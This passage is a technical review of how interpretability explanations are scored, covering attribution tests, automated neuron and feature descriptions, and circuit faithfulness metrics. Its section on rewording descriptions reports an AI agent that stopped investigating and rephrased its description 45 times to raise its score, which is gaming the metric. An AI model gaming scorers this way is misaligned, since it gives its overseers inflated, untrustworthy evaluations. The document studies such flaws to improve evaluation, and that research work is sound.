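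The argument is not entirely circular. The bicycle arithmetic and the point about words or pixels that remain in only one class both hold whichever method scores better. The plain gradient's poor results also have some outside support. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) compared images reduced to their top-ranked pixels with images reduced to their bottom-ranked pixels, and found a difference close to zero for the gradients of ordinary networks. But that test also involves retraining, so it could share some of ROAR's faults.

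The expectation is questionable, because Madsen and colleagues had already found in 2021 that Integrated Gradients is not reliably better than the plain gradient on text, using a test designed to remove redundancy. Cai and colleagues also blamed the test when Integrated Gradients failed under ROAR, but they blame the method when it fails on SwinT. Both explanations could be correct, but it is then hard to see which result would have counted against the new score.

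The test also favours Integrated Gradients, the expected winner, because it fills deleted pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses to define a missing input. Picard and colleagues showed that such a match can decide the ranking.

The sign of a pixel's gradient shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the output, not whether the pixel is evidence for or against the class. A dark pixel can be good evidence for the class and still have a negative gradient. Keeping the pixels with the most positive gradients therefore puts the plain gradient and SmoothGrad at a disadvantage unrelated to how well they find important pixels.

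The deletion half of the comparison ignores signs, and the expected order is much less clear in its results. On ResNet-50, SmoothGrad did more damage than Integrated Gradients at every deletion level from 10% to 80%. On STL-10, accuracy with 90% of the pixels deleted was 13.2% for both Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient. On CIFAR-10, none of the three methods beat random deletion at the 90% level, even with signs ignored.

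The smoothed version's recovery on SwinT is a better test, because the explanation for the collapse predicts it. But ordinary SmoothGrad also scored well on SwinT (14.43), and Song and colleagues had found that smoother maps get better scores under ROAR and ROAD for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Cai and colleagues did not check whether KAFT-C has the same bias.

### A case with a known answer

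A model whose workings are known gives a way out of the circle, and the table with two copies of the label is such a case. The model uses column A. A correct map puts A first, and a wrong map puts B first. Each test deletes or keeps one column, and the accuracies follow from the set-up:

| Test | Correct map | Wrong map |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR (lower is better) | 100% | 100% |
| KEAR (higher is better) | 100% | 100% |
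| KAFT-C (higher is better) | 100% | 50% or 100% |
| Deletion without retraining (lower is better) | 50% | 100% |

ROAR gives both maps the worst possible score, and KEAR gives both the best possible score. KEAR doesn't penalise the correct map, but its scores don't show which copy the model uses, because a new model works equally well when trained on either.

KAFT-C can distinguish the two maps if the frozen layers don't use column B. If those layers pass B on and only the final layer ignores it, adjusting the final layer is enough to make the model use B, and the wrong map again gets a perfect score. Only the test without retraining always distinguishes the two maps. It works well here because the model's output depends on a single yes/no column, so the output can't vary once that column is filled with a constant. An image network's output could still be affected by the constant fill.

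## Neuron descriptions can be scored without being read

An attribution map explains one prediction by ranking its inputs. Another kind of explanation describes in plain English what one part of a model responds to, for example "words related to American football positions". Large models have too many parts for people to describe by hand, so researchers have one language model write the descriptions and another help grade them. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that the test items often give away their answers. On some items, a rule that ignores the description scores better than the language models that read it.

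### Simulation

A neuron is a unit in a network whose activity is a number that changes with every token. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, and to grade the descriptions:

1. Show GPT-4 some texts that make the neuron very active, and ask for a short description of what it responds to.
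2. Give only the description to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, and ask it to predict the neuron's activity at each token of the test texts.
3. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

With a for the real activity, p for the prediction and a bar for an average over all tokens, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Suppose the real activity on four tokens is 0, 0, 0, 8 and the simulator predicts 0, 2, 0, 6. Both averages are 2, so the correlation is r = 32 ÷ √(48 × 24) = 0.94. A perfect prediction scores 1, and an unrelated one scores about 0.

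Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of texts may not activate them at all. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains that Bills and colleagues therefore also tested on a mixture of random texts and the texts that activate the neuron most. They also had a stricter test, which puts the simulated activity into the model and measures how much its output changes, but it was too expensive to use widely.

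OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked the descriptions that GPT-4 rated best and found that even these were often wrong about when the neuron is active.

### Detection and fuzzing

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. Researchers now often describe the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. An SAE can have millions of features, so simulating them all takes a lot of compute. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI proposed two tests that need less compute, detection and fuzzing.

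In detection, a language model reads the description and several short texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature for American football positions, especially the tight end. The right answer is yes for a text about "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

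Fuzzing also marks some of the tokens, and the language model judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. The marked tokens fit if they are "tight end", but not if they are "about" and "men" in a sentence about coaches.

Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, which documents the fuzzing scores on a public website for SAE features, gives the formula:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positives accepted + share of negatives rejected)

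A positive is an item where the right answer is yes. In a test with 20 positives and 5 negatives, a scorer that always answers yes is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

Paulo and colleagues estimated that using a Llama model to score 100,000 features by fuzzing would cost $676, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. They also had people rate how well descriptions matched the texts. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

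Fuzzing can be much easier than simulation, though. One feature, described as responding to web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The simulator had to identify which part of an address activates the feature, while the fuzzing scorer only had to distinguish marked web addresses from other marked text.

### Say yes if the centre token is marked

Chen took 500 random features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and collected the 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for them. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B had each scored 500 of the runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored one. The software that built the test items worked like this:

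1. For a positive, it takes a text in which the feature is active and cuts out 17 tokens around the most active one. That token is therefore nearly always the ninth.
2. It marks every token with at least 30% of the peak activity, which includes the peak itself.
3. For a negative, it takes a text in which the feature is inactive and marks tokens at random positions. But it restarts the random number generator from the same seed every time, so the marks land on the same positions in all of a feature's negatives, and almost never on the ninth token.

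So the answer can be predicted from the position of the marks alone. The rule "say yes if the centre token is marked" reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models averaged 0.838 on the same runs (0.864 for Gemini and 0.812 for Llama). Chen calls such rules explanation-free, since they would score just as well if every description were false or blank.

### How much the marks can reveal

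The number of marks is a second cue. According to Neuronpedia, negatives have the same proportion of marked tokens as positives, but Chen found an average of 3.6 marks on negatives and 1.9 on positives. The software decides how many marks to put on negatives by counting every active token in the positives, including the weak ones it leaves unmarked. Answering yes unless an item has the number of marks given to negatives scores 0.969.

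Chen gives a limit on what any rule of this kind can score:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + total variation distance)

The total variation distance measures how different two probability distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). To compute it, add up the differences between the probabilities and halve the total. Suppose the numbers of marks are distributed as follows:

| Number of marks | Positives | Negatives | Difference |
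|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 30% | 0% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 0.9 |

The distance is ½ × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.9) = 0.9, so no rule that only counts marks can score above ½ × (1 + 0.9) = 0.95. The rule "say yes unless there are four marks" reaches this limit, because it accepts 90% of the positives and rejects all the negatives.

The bound holds because balanced accuracy equals ½ × (1 + share of positives accepted − share of negatives accepted). The total variation distance is the largest gap between those two shares that a rule based only on the marks can achieve.

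If positives and negatives have the same distribution of marks, the distance is 0 and every such rule scores exactly 0.5. A possible fix, then, is to give each negative the marks of a randomly chosen positive. Chen worked this out mathematically but did not build the items.

Removing one cue can leave another. In 27 newer Neuronpedia runs on a Gemma model, the texts are longer and the peak can be anywhere, so the centre rule scores only 0.552. But counting marks still scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. EleutherAI's current software, Delphi, doesn't centre its texts by default, but it always marks a token three-quarters of the way through each negative. That position has a mark in only 4.3% of positives, so a rule that says yes whenever it is unmarked scores 0.978.

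Chen also found that Delphi's 50 test examples for each feature mistakenly included ten that had been shown to the model that wrote the description.

### Guessing which texts are active

The texts used in simulation have no marks, but Chen found a cue in the order of OpenAI's test texts. For each neuron, the published files list the five texts with the highest activity first, followed by the random texts. Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five texts and 0 for every other token. Over 400 neurons, these predictions scored an average of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations.

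The rule doesn't identify which tokens in a text are active, but it still scores well because the correlation pools the tokens of all the texts. For example, if one four-token text has activity 0, 8, 0, 0 and another has none, predicting 1 for every token in the first and 0 for every token in the second gives a correlation of 0.38, even though three of the four tokens in the first text are inactive.

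GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so it can't have used this cue. Chen also thought of the rule only after looking at the data. The result shows that, under this score, a simulator that recognises the right kind of text but not which tokens matter can beat one that partly recognises both.

### A test without the position cue

Chen then built new simulation items for 49 of the features from ordinary web text. Each feature got about ten excerpts of 64 tokens, half of them containing the feature, with its peak at a random position. Guessing the same position every time now scored only 0.015, even when the best position was chosen with hindsight.

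The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of generating text. It scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions between features. Most of the 0.331 came from picking out the right tokens within an excerpt, so Jev must have been using the descriptions.

The result favours a commercial product, but there is no sign that Chen, the paper's only author, has ties to TypeSafe AI. Chen declares no affiliation with the company and no funding from it, used the product's public interface, and works for a different company, Dimension Gate. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) names Diogo Almeida as TypeSafe AI's chief executive. Most of this evidence comes from Chen's own declaration.

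*Typed Decision Models* (2026) notes that Jev's architecture and training data are not public, so outsiders can't examine it closely. But the fuzzing cues don't depend on Jev, and an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, also passed the main check on the new items, scoring 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Two open models of the same type as Jev failed a similar check on OpenAI's neurons. Chen presents Jev only as proof that a scorer can pass.

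### Has anyone used the cues?

The figure of 0.979 depends on reconstructed marks. Neuronpedia stores the texts and the language models' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. If the original runs used a different seed, their marks on the negatives were in different places from those in Chen's reconstruction.

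Chen therefore recalculated the score with those marks placed at random. The centre rule's score falls to 0.880, because 3.6 marks among 17 tokens hit the centre about a fifth of the time. The rule then beats the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not a statistically significant lead. The counting rule still scores 0.969, because it doesn't depend on where the marks are. So there is strong evidence that the items give away their answers, but weaker evidence that the centre token in particular does.

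The language models don't seem to have followed the centre cue, though the evidence comes from very few items. If they had followed it, they would have rejected positives with an unmarked centre. On a smaller set of 50 features, Chen found 11 such positives for each of three language models, and each model accepted nine or ten of them. The models also rejected all five negatives with a marked centre, which the cue would have led them to accept.

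An earlier result by Paulo and colleagues also suggests that language models don't rely on the marks. When they gave Llama 3.1 70B random descriptions, its median fuzzing score was 0.51, compared with about 0.76 for real ones. A scorer that judged by the marks would have done well with either. But their test items differed from Neuronpedia's, and Chen couldn't rule out some use of the counting cue. The language models did better on features where counting marks worked better, though those features may have been easier.

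Even if nobody exploits the cues, they could do harm by changing which features look well described. Chen specified a test for this in advance, using Jev's simulation scores for 49 features. The scores on Neuronpedia's centred texts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the scores on the new excerpts, and only 0.51 with how well guessing the centre worked. By Chen's rule, this did not show that the cue changes the ranking. But the test could easily miss a partial change. With artificial data, it began to detect a change only when the cue made up about 60% of the score.

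The average score did fall, from 0.478 on the centred texts to 0.331 on the new ones. Some of the drop may be because the length and mix of the texts also changed.

The cues are the biggest problem for a scorer trained on items that contain them. Chen trained a small network with descriptions to predict activity on the centred texts, and it scored 0.526. The same network trained without descriptions scored 0.438, so most of the first network's score did not depend on them. On the new excerpts, the first network scored only 0.193.

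So these scores can be gamed by using the cues, but nobody has shown that anyone has done it. The obvious way requires control of the scorer, just as the ERASER wrapper required control of the classifier. Another way may be to put the rule in the description itself, which Chen did not test. If the description were "the token in the middle of the excerpt", a scorer that applied it literally would get almost every item on Neuronpedia right.

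### Rewording a description to please the scorer

Parkhamchuk and Payne's *Automating interpretability with agents* gives better evidence of gaming by a different route. It describes an AI agent they built in late 2025 to improve on Delphi's descriptions. The agent could run experiments on a feature and check the score of each draft. For one feature, it stopped investigating and rephrased its description 45 times, trying to gain 2%. A simple script did better than both the agent and Delphi by trying several ways of writing a description and keeping the highest-scoring one.

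Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that all their approaches drifted towards "gaming the scoring method rather than producing better explanations". This fits the definition of gaming even though nobody intended it, provided the descriptions were no more faithful.

They also asked human experts to describe 27 of the features. The experts' descriptions averaged 58% on detection, compared with 81% for the agent and 85% for Delphi. For one feature, Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while an expert's description, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the experts were more accurate and that the extra detail confused the scorer.

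They may be right, but they judged accuracy by their own criteria, and 27 features is a small sample. A description is also flawed if another reader can't apply it. Still, a faithful description of a complicated feature will often need qualifications, and a developer who selects descriptions by score will tend to lose those qualifications.

### Reporting the best explanation-free rule

As a safeguard, Chen proposes publishing the scorer's result alongside that of the best rule that doesn't use the explanations, tested on the same items. A reader who saw 0.838 for the scorer and 0.979 for the rule would know that something was wrong with the test. Chen would count a score as evidence about a description only if it beats every such rule and falls to the best rule's level or below when the descriptions are shuffled.

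Comparing with a rule that ignores the descriptions shows whether the items reveal the answers, and shuffling the descriptions shows whether this particular scorer uses them. Requiring both conditions is arguably too strict for an ordinary language model. If its score drops from 0.84 to 0.5 with the wrong descriptions, it is clearly using their content, even if such a rule could score 0.98. The comparison matters more for scorers trained or tuned on the items, because training can teach them to use whatever cue reveals the answers.

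Someone also has to think of the right rule to test. On the Gemma runs, the centre rule scored a reassuring 0.552, but the counting rule scored 0.981. Reporting only the centre rule would have hidden the problem. Choosing rules after looking at the data creates the opposite problem, because the best of many rules can score well by luck. Chen therefore recommends naming the rules in advance and removing known cues from the items. For simulation, Chen also recommends reporting separately how well the scorer picks out tokens within each text.

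Even a score that passes both checks shows only that the description helps predict the feature's activity on those items. The score may still depend on how the test was set up, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that features of an untrained network can score about as well as those of a trained one.

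## High scores on untrained networks, and scores that move with the test settings

A score for explanations of what a language model has learned should be low for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by scoring features of trained and untrained networks.

### Five versions of the same model

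Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with random weights, drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replace;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token) left in place;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
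- a control, which is the trained model with a new random vector for a token every time it appears, so that "cat" never looks the same twice.

They trained SAEs at several layers of each version and picked 100 features at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B then described the features and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the scorer rates a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

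On the largest model, the results for the trained network and the three random ones overlap, while the control stays near 0.5. Detection gave similar results, as did training SAEs on ten times as much text for some of the models.

The control has all the trained weights but scores at chance, while networks with random weights score well as long as each token keeps the same vector. A high score therefore seems to depend much more on consistent token vectors than on training.

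Random networks did score lower than trained ones at the smallest sizes, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which these scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers, and a study of chess games in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models. They suspect that chess differs from language because a useful concept in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

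### Is the score too lenient, or are the descriptions true?

High scores on untrained networks could mean that the score rewards simple patterns in the text, whether or not the description captures what the feature does. They could also mean that random networks contain features people can describe, in which case the descriptions are correct but give no information about learning. The paper's original title, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", was closer to the second reading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites the paper under that title.

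It is easy to see how a random network could contain such features. Suppose the input vector x is a mixture of a few ingredients:

x = Dz + noise

Here z lists how much of each ingredient is present (mostly zeros) and D turns the list into a vector. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The same few components are still there in new directions, and an SAE can look for them as before. Real layers also contain steps other than multiplication. In small experiments with artificial data, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

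The published examples fit the second reading quite well. One feature of an untrained network is active on the word "papers", whether the text is about coursework, sandpaper or car insurance, and its description names that word. Other features respond to "small" or "tasks".

But there is also evidence that the scoring is lenient. One feature of the trained model has five example texts, all about Procter & Gamble. Its description is vaguely about fragments of words and doesn't mention the company, yet it scores 0.713.

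To measure how simple the features are, the researchers computed the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "tasks" has an entropy of zero. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features. In the random networks it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way.

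In the random networks, features spread over many tokens also tended to get low scores. The trained model had some features with high entropy and high scores, meaning they respond to many different words but still have a description that works. So the score can detect more complex features when they exist. Averaging over 100 features hides this, because a single-word feature, such as one for "small", counts as much as any other.

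Harder test items would help show which of the two readings is right. If a description says "the word 'papers' in the sense of documents", the test should include texts about sandpaper. A description that is true of a random network's feature would still score well on such items, but one that had scored well only because the test was easy would not. Comparing trained and random networks on features of equal entropy would also help. On the present evidence, the second reading probably explains most of the result, since many single-token descriptions are right. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs find more in trained models, not that they find nothing more.

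Researchers still often compare scores with random guessing. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) introduces a language model designed to have few neurons active at once, and tests descriptions of 100 neurons on 20 texts each. The new model scores 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width and 0.5 for random guessing. The paper reasonably attributes the gain to sparsity. But a sparse network with random weights might also have many neurons that respond to a single word, so its score would be a much harder baseline to beat than 0.5.

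### How much the settings matter

A score can also change when the network and its features stay the same. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the test on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They changed one setting at a time:

- the corpus (general web text from two collections, Wikipedia, or computer code);
- the draw, meaning which ten texts they sampled from the hundred that activate a feature most;
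- the explainer, meaning which of two language models wrote the description;
- the phrasing, with three paraphrases of each description;
- the SAE architecture, with three designs.

They aimed for about 250 features in each experiment and always used the same language model as scorer. The scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which measures whether a feature's strongest activity is confined to the concept in its description. They then estimated how much of the variance in each score came from each setting, in percent:

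| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Phrasing | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
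| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Architecture, which researchers usually want to compare, never accounts for more than 15% of the variance. The exact figures are uncertain, because the paper's text gives 59% for the effect of the draw on Pythia's simulation scores, while its table gives 50%. The shares also add up to about 100% without any contribution from differences between features, so they appear to describe only the variance that the five settings produce. They also depend on the options tested. For example, computer code is a deliberately distant corpus, and a feature may have good reason to behave differently there.

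The draw has a surprisingly regular effect. These are the average simulation scores in the five draws:

| Model | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

If each feature had its own independent sample of texts, chance differences should nearly cancel out over 150 or more features, and the scores of two unrelated models should not rise and fall together. Something shared by all the features in a draw probably moved the scores, perhaps a random seed that picked texts of the same ranks, in the same order, for every feature. Chen found a seed problem of this kind in Neuronpedia's fuzzing items. If that happened here, much of the 50% is an artifact of this experiment, though it also shows how an unnoticed setting can move a score.

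Van der Ben and colleagues' conclusion about fuzzing also calls for caution. They call it unreliable under every condition because even paraphrasing a description changes which features score well. But their average fuzzing scores all lie between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above guessing. A test that close to chance mostly measures noise, and other groups have obtained much higher fuzzing scores.

### Rankings that don't repeat

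People often use these scores to select features, for example to study the ten best-described ones by hand. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore checked how much the top ten features from one run overlap with the top ten from another. They measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either list, and compared it with the value expected by chance.

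For simulation on Pythia, the overlap between draws was 0.82 times chance, so two top-ten lists shared less than one feature on average. This result is more robust than the variance shares, because shifting every feature's score equally does not change the ranking. Paraphrasing changed the top ten far less, with an overlap of 28 times chance, or about seven shared features out of ten.

Changes in a feature's simulation score may have little to do with its description. In three of the draws, the explainer described one feature in the same words, as algebraic equations, variable assignments and mathematical expressions. Its simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008, while its detection score was 0.650 every time.

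### Raising a score without cheating

Suppose a team is testing a new SAE. Its first run happens to use draw 4 and gives an average score of −0.12. A negative score looks like a bug, so the team checks the code, changes the seed and gets 0.52. That looks sensible, so the team never runs draw 3. It has kept the better of two results because it investigated only the bad one.

Those two draws on Pythia differ by 0.646, while the best and worst SAE architectures differ by 0.154 (0.756 for a standard SAE and 0.602 for a type called Matryoshka). On Apertus, Matryoshka scored higher than the standard design. If the team compares its 0.52 with a score from another paper, the settings could easily determine which score is higher.

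A score could rise this way without a better explanation, though van der Ben and colleagues give no evidence that a particular team has done this. Comparing two SAEs is safer when both are tested with the same corpus, draws and explainer, because much of the shift then affects both. The paper recommends repeating the test over several draws and reporting how well the scores and rankings agree, along with the corpus, sampling method and explainer version. It also recommends treating a top-ten overlap of less than twice the level expected by chance as a warning.

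### Descriptions that are too broad

More repetition can't help if the formula ignores a certain kind of error. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that is active on pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Three possible scores are:

- recall, the share of the neuron's active pictures that the description covers;
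- precision, the share of the pictures covered by the description that activate the neuron;
- intersection over union (IoU), the number of pictures that do both divided by the number that do either.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't tell "pet" from "animal", and precision can't tell "pet" from "cat". Only IoU picks out the right answer.

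The researchers turned this into two sanity checks. Both start with the correct labels for a concept, which mark the inputs where it is present. One check deletes half of these labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. The other labels random extra inputs until the number of labels doubles, to imitate a description that is too broad. A metric passes if its score falls for more than 90% of neurons in both checks. Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

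Balanced accuracy and AUC, the usual scores for detection and fuzzing, failed a test in which Oikarinen and colleagues doubled the labels. Balanced accuracy fell for only 54% of real neurons and AUC for 59%. This happens because most neurons and features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 10 texts out of 10,000, and a description covers those 10 plus 10 others. The description covers every positive and excludes 99.9% of the negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995. Its F1 is 0.67 because half the texts it covers are negatives.

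Correlation, the formula behind simulation scores, passes with randomly chosen inputs but fails with the mixture of top-activating and random texts that Bills and colleagues also used. Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed this on neurons whose concepts they already knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer. They measured how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where a perfect score is 1. Correlation scored 0.88 with random inputs, the highest of all the metrics, and 0.66 with the mixture.

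Passing is a minimum requirement, as the researchers say. Cosine similarity passes although it depends heavily on a neuron's average activity.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, had explained the same weakness in 2023. For example, a neuron might be active only on "2000" but be described as active on "the years 2000 and 2001". The test uses five top-activating texts, which all contain "2000", and five random ones, so it can reveal the mistake only if a random text contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

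Huang and colleagues tested 300 neuron descriptions with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They had a language model write sentences that fit each description, and searched for other texts that activated the neuron. On average, 64% of the fitting examples activated the neuron, and the descriptions covered 50% of the examples that activated it, for an F1 of 0.56. Descriptions paired with the wrong neuron scored zero, so the real ones do contain information, but they are much less accurate than a score of 0.8 suggests.

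### Does the neuron do anything?

Even a perfect account of when a neuron is active doesn't establish that the model uses that neuron. Huang and colleagues tested for use by copying a neuron's activity from one input to another. GPT-2 XL should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers reran that prompt with the neuron's activity copied from "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, its answer should change to 2001.

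They found no task in which swapping one neuron was enough, so they swapped groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned the same concept (numbers, verbs, time expressions or places), starting with the highest-scoring descriptions. They compared these groups with random neurons and with the neurons whose measured activity tracked the concept most closely.

The groups of neurons chosen by description changed the model's answers about as often as random neurons did. Numbers were the one exception, and even there the neurons chosen by activity did far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen by activity accounted for 80% of the causal effect. So it was possible to find the neurons that matter, but not by using the descriptions and their scores.

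The simulation score is defensible because it measures only how well a description predicts a neuron's activity. Oikarinen and colleagues also limit themselves to this question. But it is a mistake to read a high score as evidence about the neuron's role in the model, which anyone who wants to edit or control the model needs to know.

Since then, researchers have begun to describe outputs as well. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the vector that a feature adds to the model's internal activity by the matrix that turns this activity into next-token scores. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the tokens with unusually high scores are the ones the feature promotes. This half of the description is optional, because it can be noisy and the method has no way to validate it.

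Steering is a direct way to check such a claim. The experimenter adds a multiple of the feature's vector d to the model's internal activity h while the model writes:

h′ = h + αd

A simple score is the share of steered texts that show the described concept minus the share of unsteered texts that do. If a feature's description is "cooking" and a judge finds cooking in 40% of the steered texts and 5% of the unsteered ones, the score is 0.35. Without the subtraction, a description like "ordinary English words" would score high because it fits nearly every text. The steering strength α has to be the same for all the features compared, or it becomes one more setting to tune.

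Steering scores should also be low for untrained networks. A random transformer produces nonsense whatever its features are, so turning up its "papers" feature should not make it write about papers. However, steering requires the model to generate new text for every feature. Van der Ben and colleagues note that description-based scores scale to millions of features and causal tests currently don't, and they leave to future work how reliable each kind is and when the two agree.

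## Circuits that score better than the mechanism they should recover

Steering tests whether one feature affects the output. A circuit explanation makes the larger claim that a particular subset of a model's components carries out a behaviour. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, which completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. In their account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others send a signal that keeps the repeated name from being copied, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI).

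To score a circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour is left.

### Switching off the rest of the model

Removed pixels need a filler, and so do switched-off components. Replacing their activity is called ablation, and there are three common ways to do it:

- zero ablation, which sets the activity to zero;
- mean ablation, which uses the component's average activity over many prompts;
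- resampling, which uses its activity on another prompt, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

Mean ablation and resampling keep what is the same in every prompt, such as the fact that a name comes next, but delete what varies, such as which name it is.

The original IOI score compares logits, the raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens:

score = (circuit's logit for Mary − circuit's logit for John) ÷ (model's logit for Mary − model's logit for John)

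If the model's logits for Mary and John are 16 and 12 and the circuit's are 13 and 10, the score is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours Mary more strongly than the model does, and a negative score means that it favours John. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a stricter version that first subtracts the difference that remains when the whole model is ablated. If that difference is 1, the score falls to (3 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1), or 67%.

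Probability difference works the same way with probabilities instead of logits. KL divergence compares all the model's probabilities p with the circuit's probabilities q:

KL = Σ p log(p ÷ q)

KL divergence is zero when the model and the circuit give identical probabilities. If the model gives Mary 80% and John 20%, and the circuit gives them 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is 0.09.

### One circuit, many scores

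Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested published circuits, changing only the test method. The IOI circuit had originally scored 87% with mean ablation of whole components. When they ablated the connections between components instead, its median score rose well above 100%. Resampling tended to give lower scores than mean ablation, and some combinations of settings gave scores below zero.

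The score also depends on whether researchers average or divide first. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, averaging before dividing gives 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. A researcher could therefore choose the settings that bring a favourite circuit closest to 100%, though Miller and colleagues don't suggest that anyone did.

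A circuit's score also depends on which connections the evaluation keeps. A search usually selects particular connections, but many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of each selected component. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in tests on five Pythia models.

### Choosing between two circuits of the same size

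A score that moves with the settings could still rank circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* on two suites of tasks. The first has ten tasks from InterpBench, a set of small artificial models with built-in circuits, so the mechanism is known. The second, their "Human suite", has four tasks, including IOI, for which researchers had already published circuits in pretrained language models.

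They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, mainly with KL, and its held-out behaviour on another 100, always under resampling. Held-out behaviour is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model, except in one task about comparing years, which counts valid answers instead. A pair is misranked if the circuit with worse held-out behaviour has the better faithfulness score.

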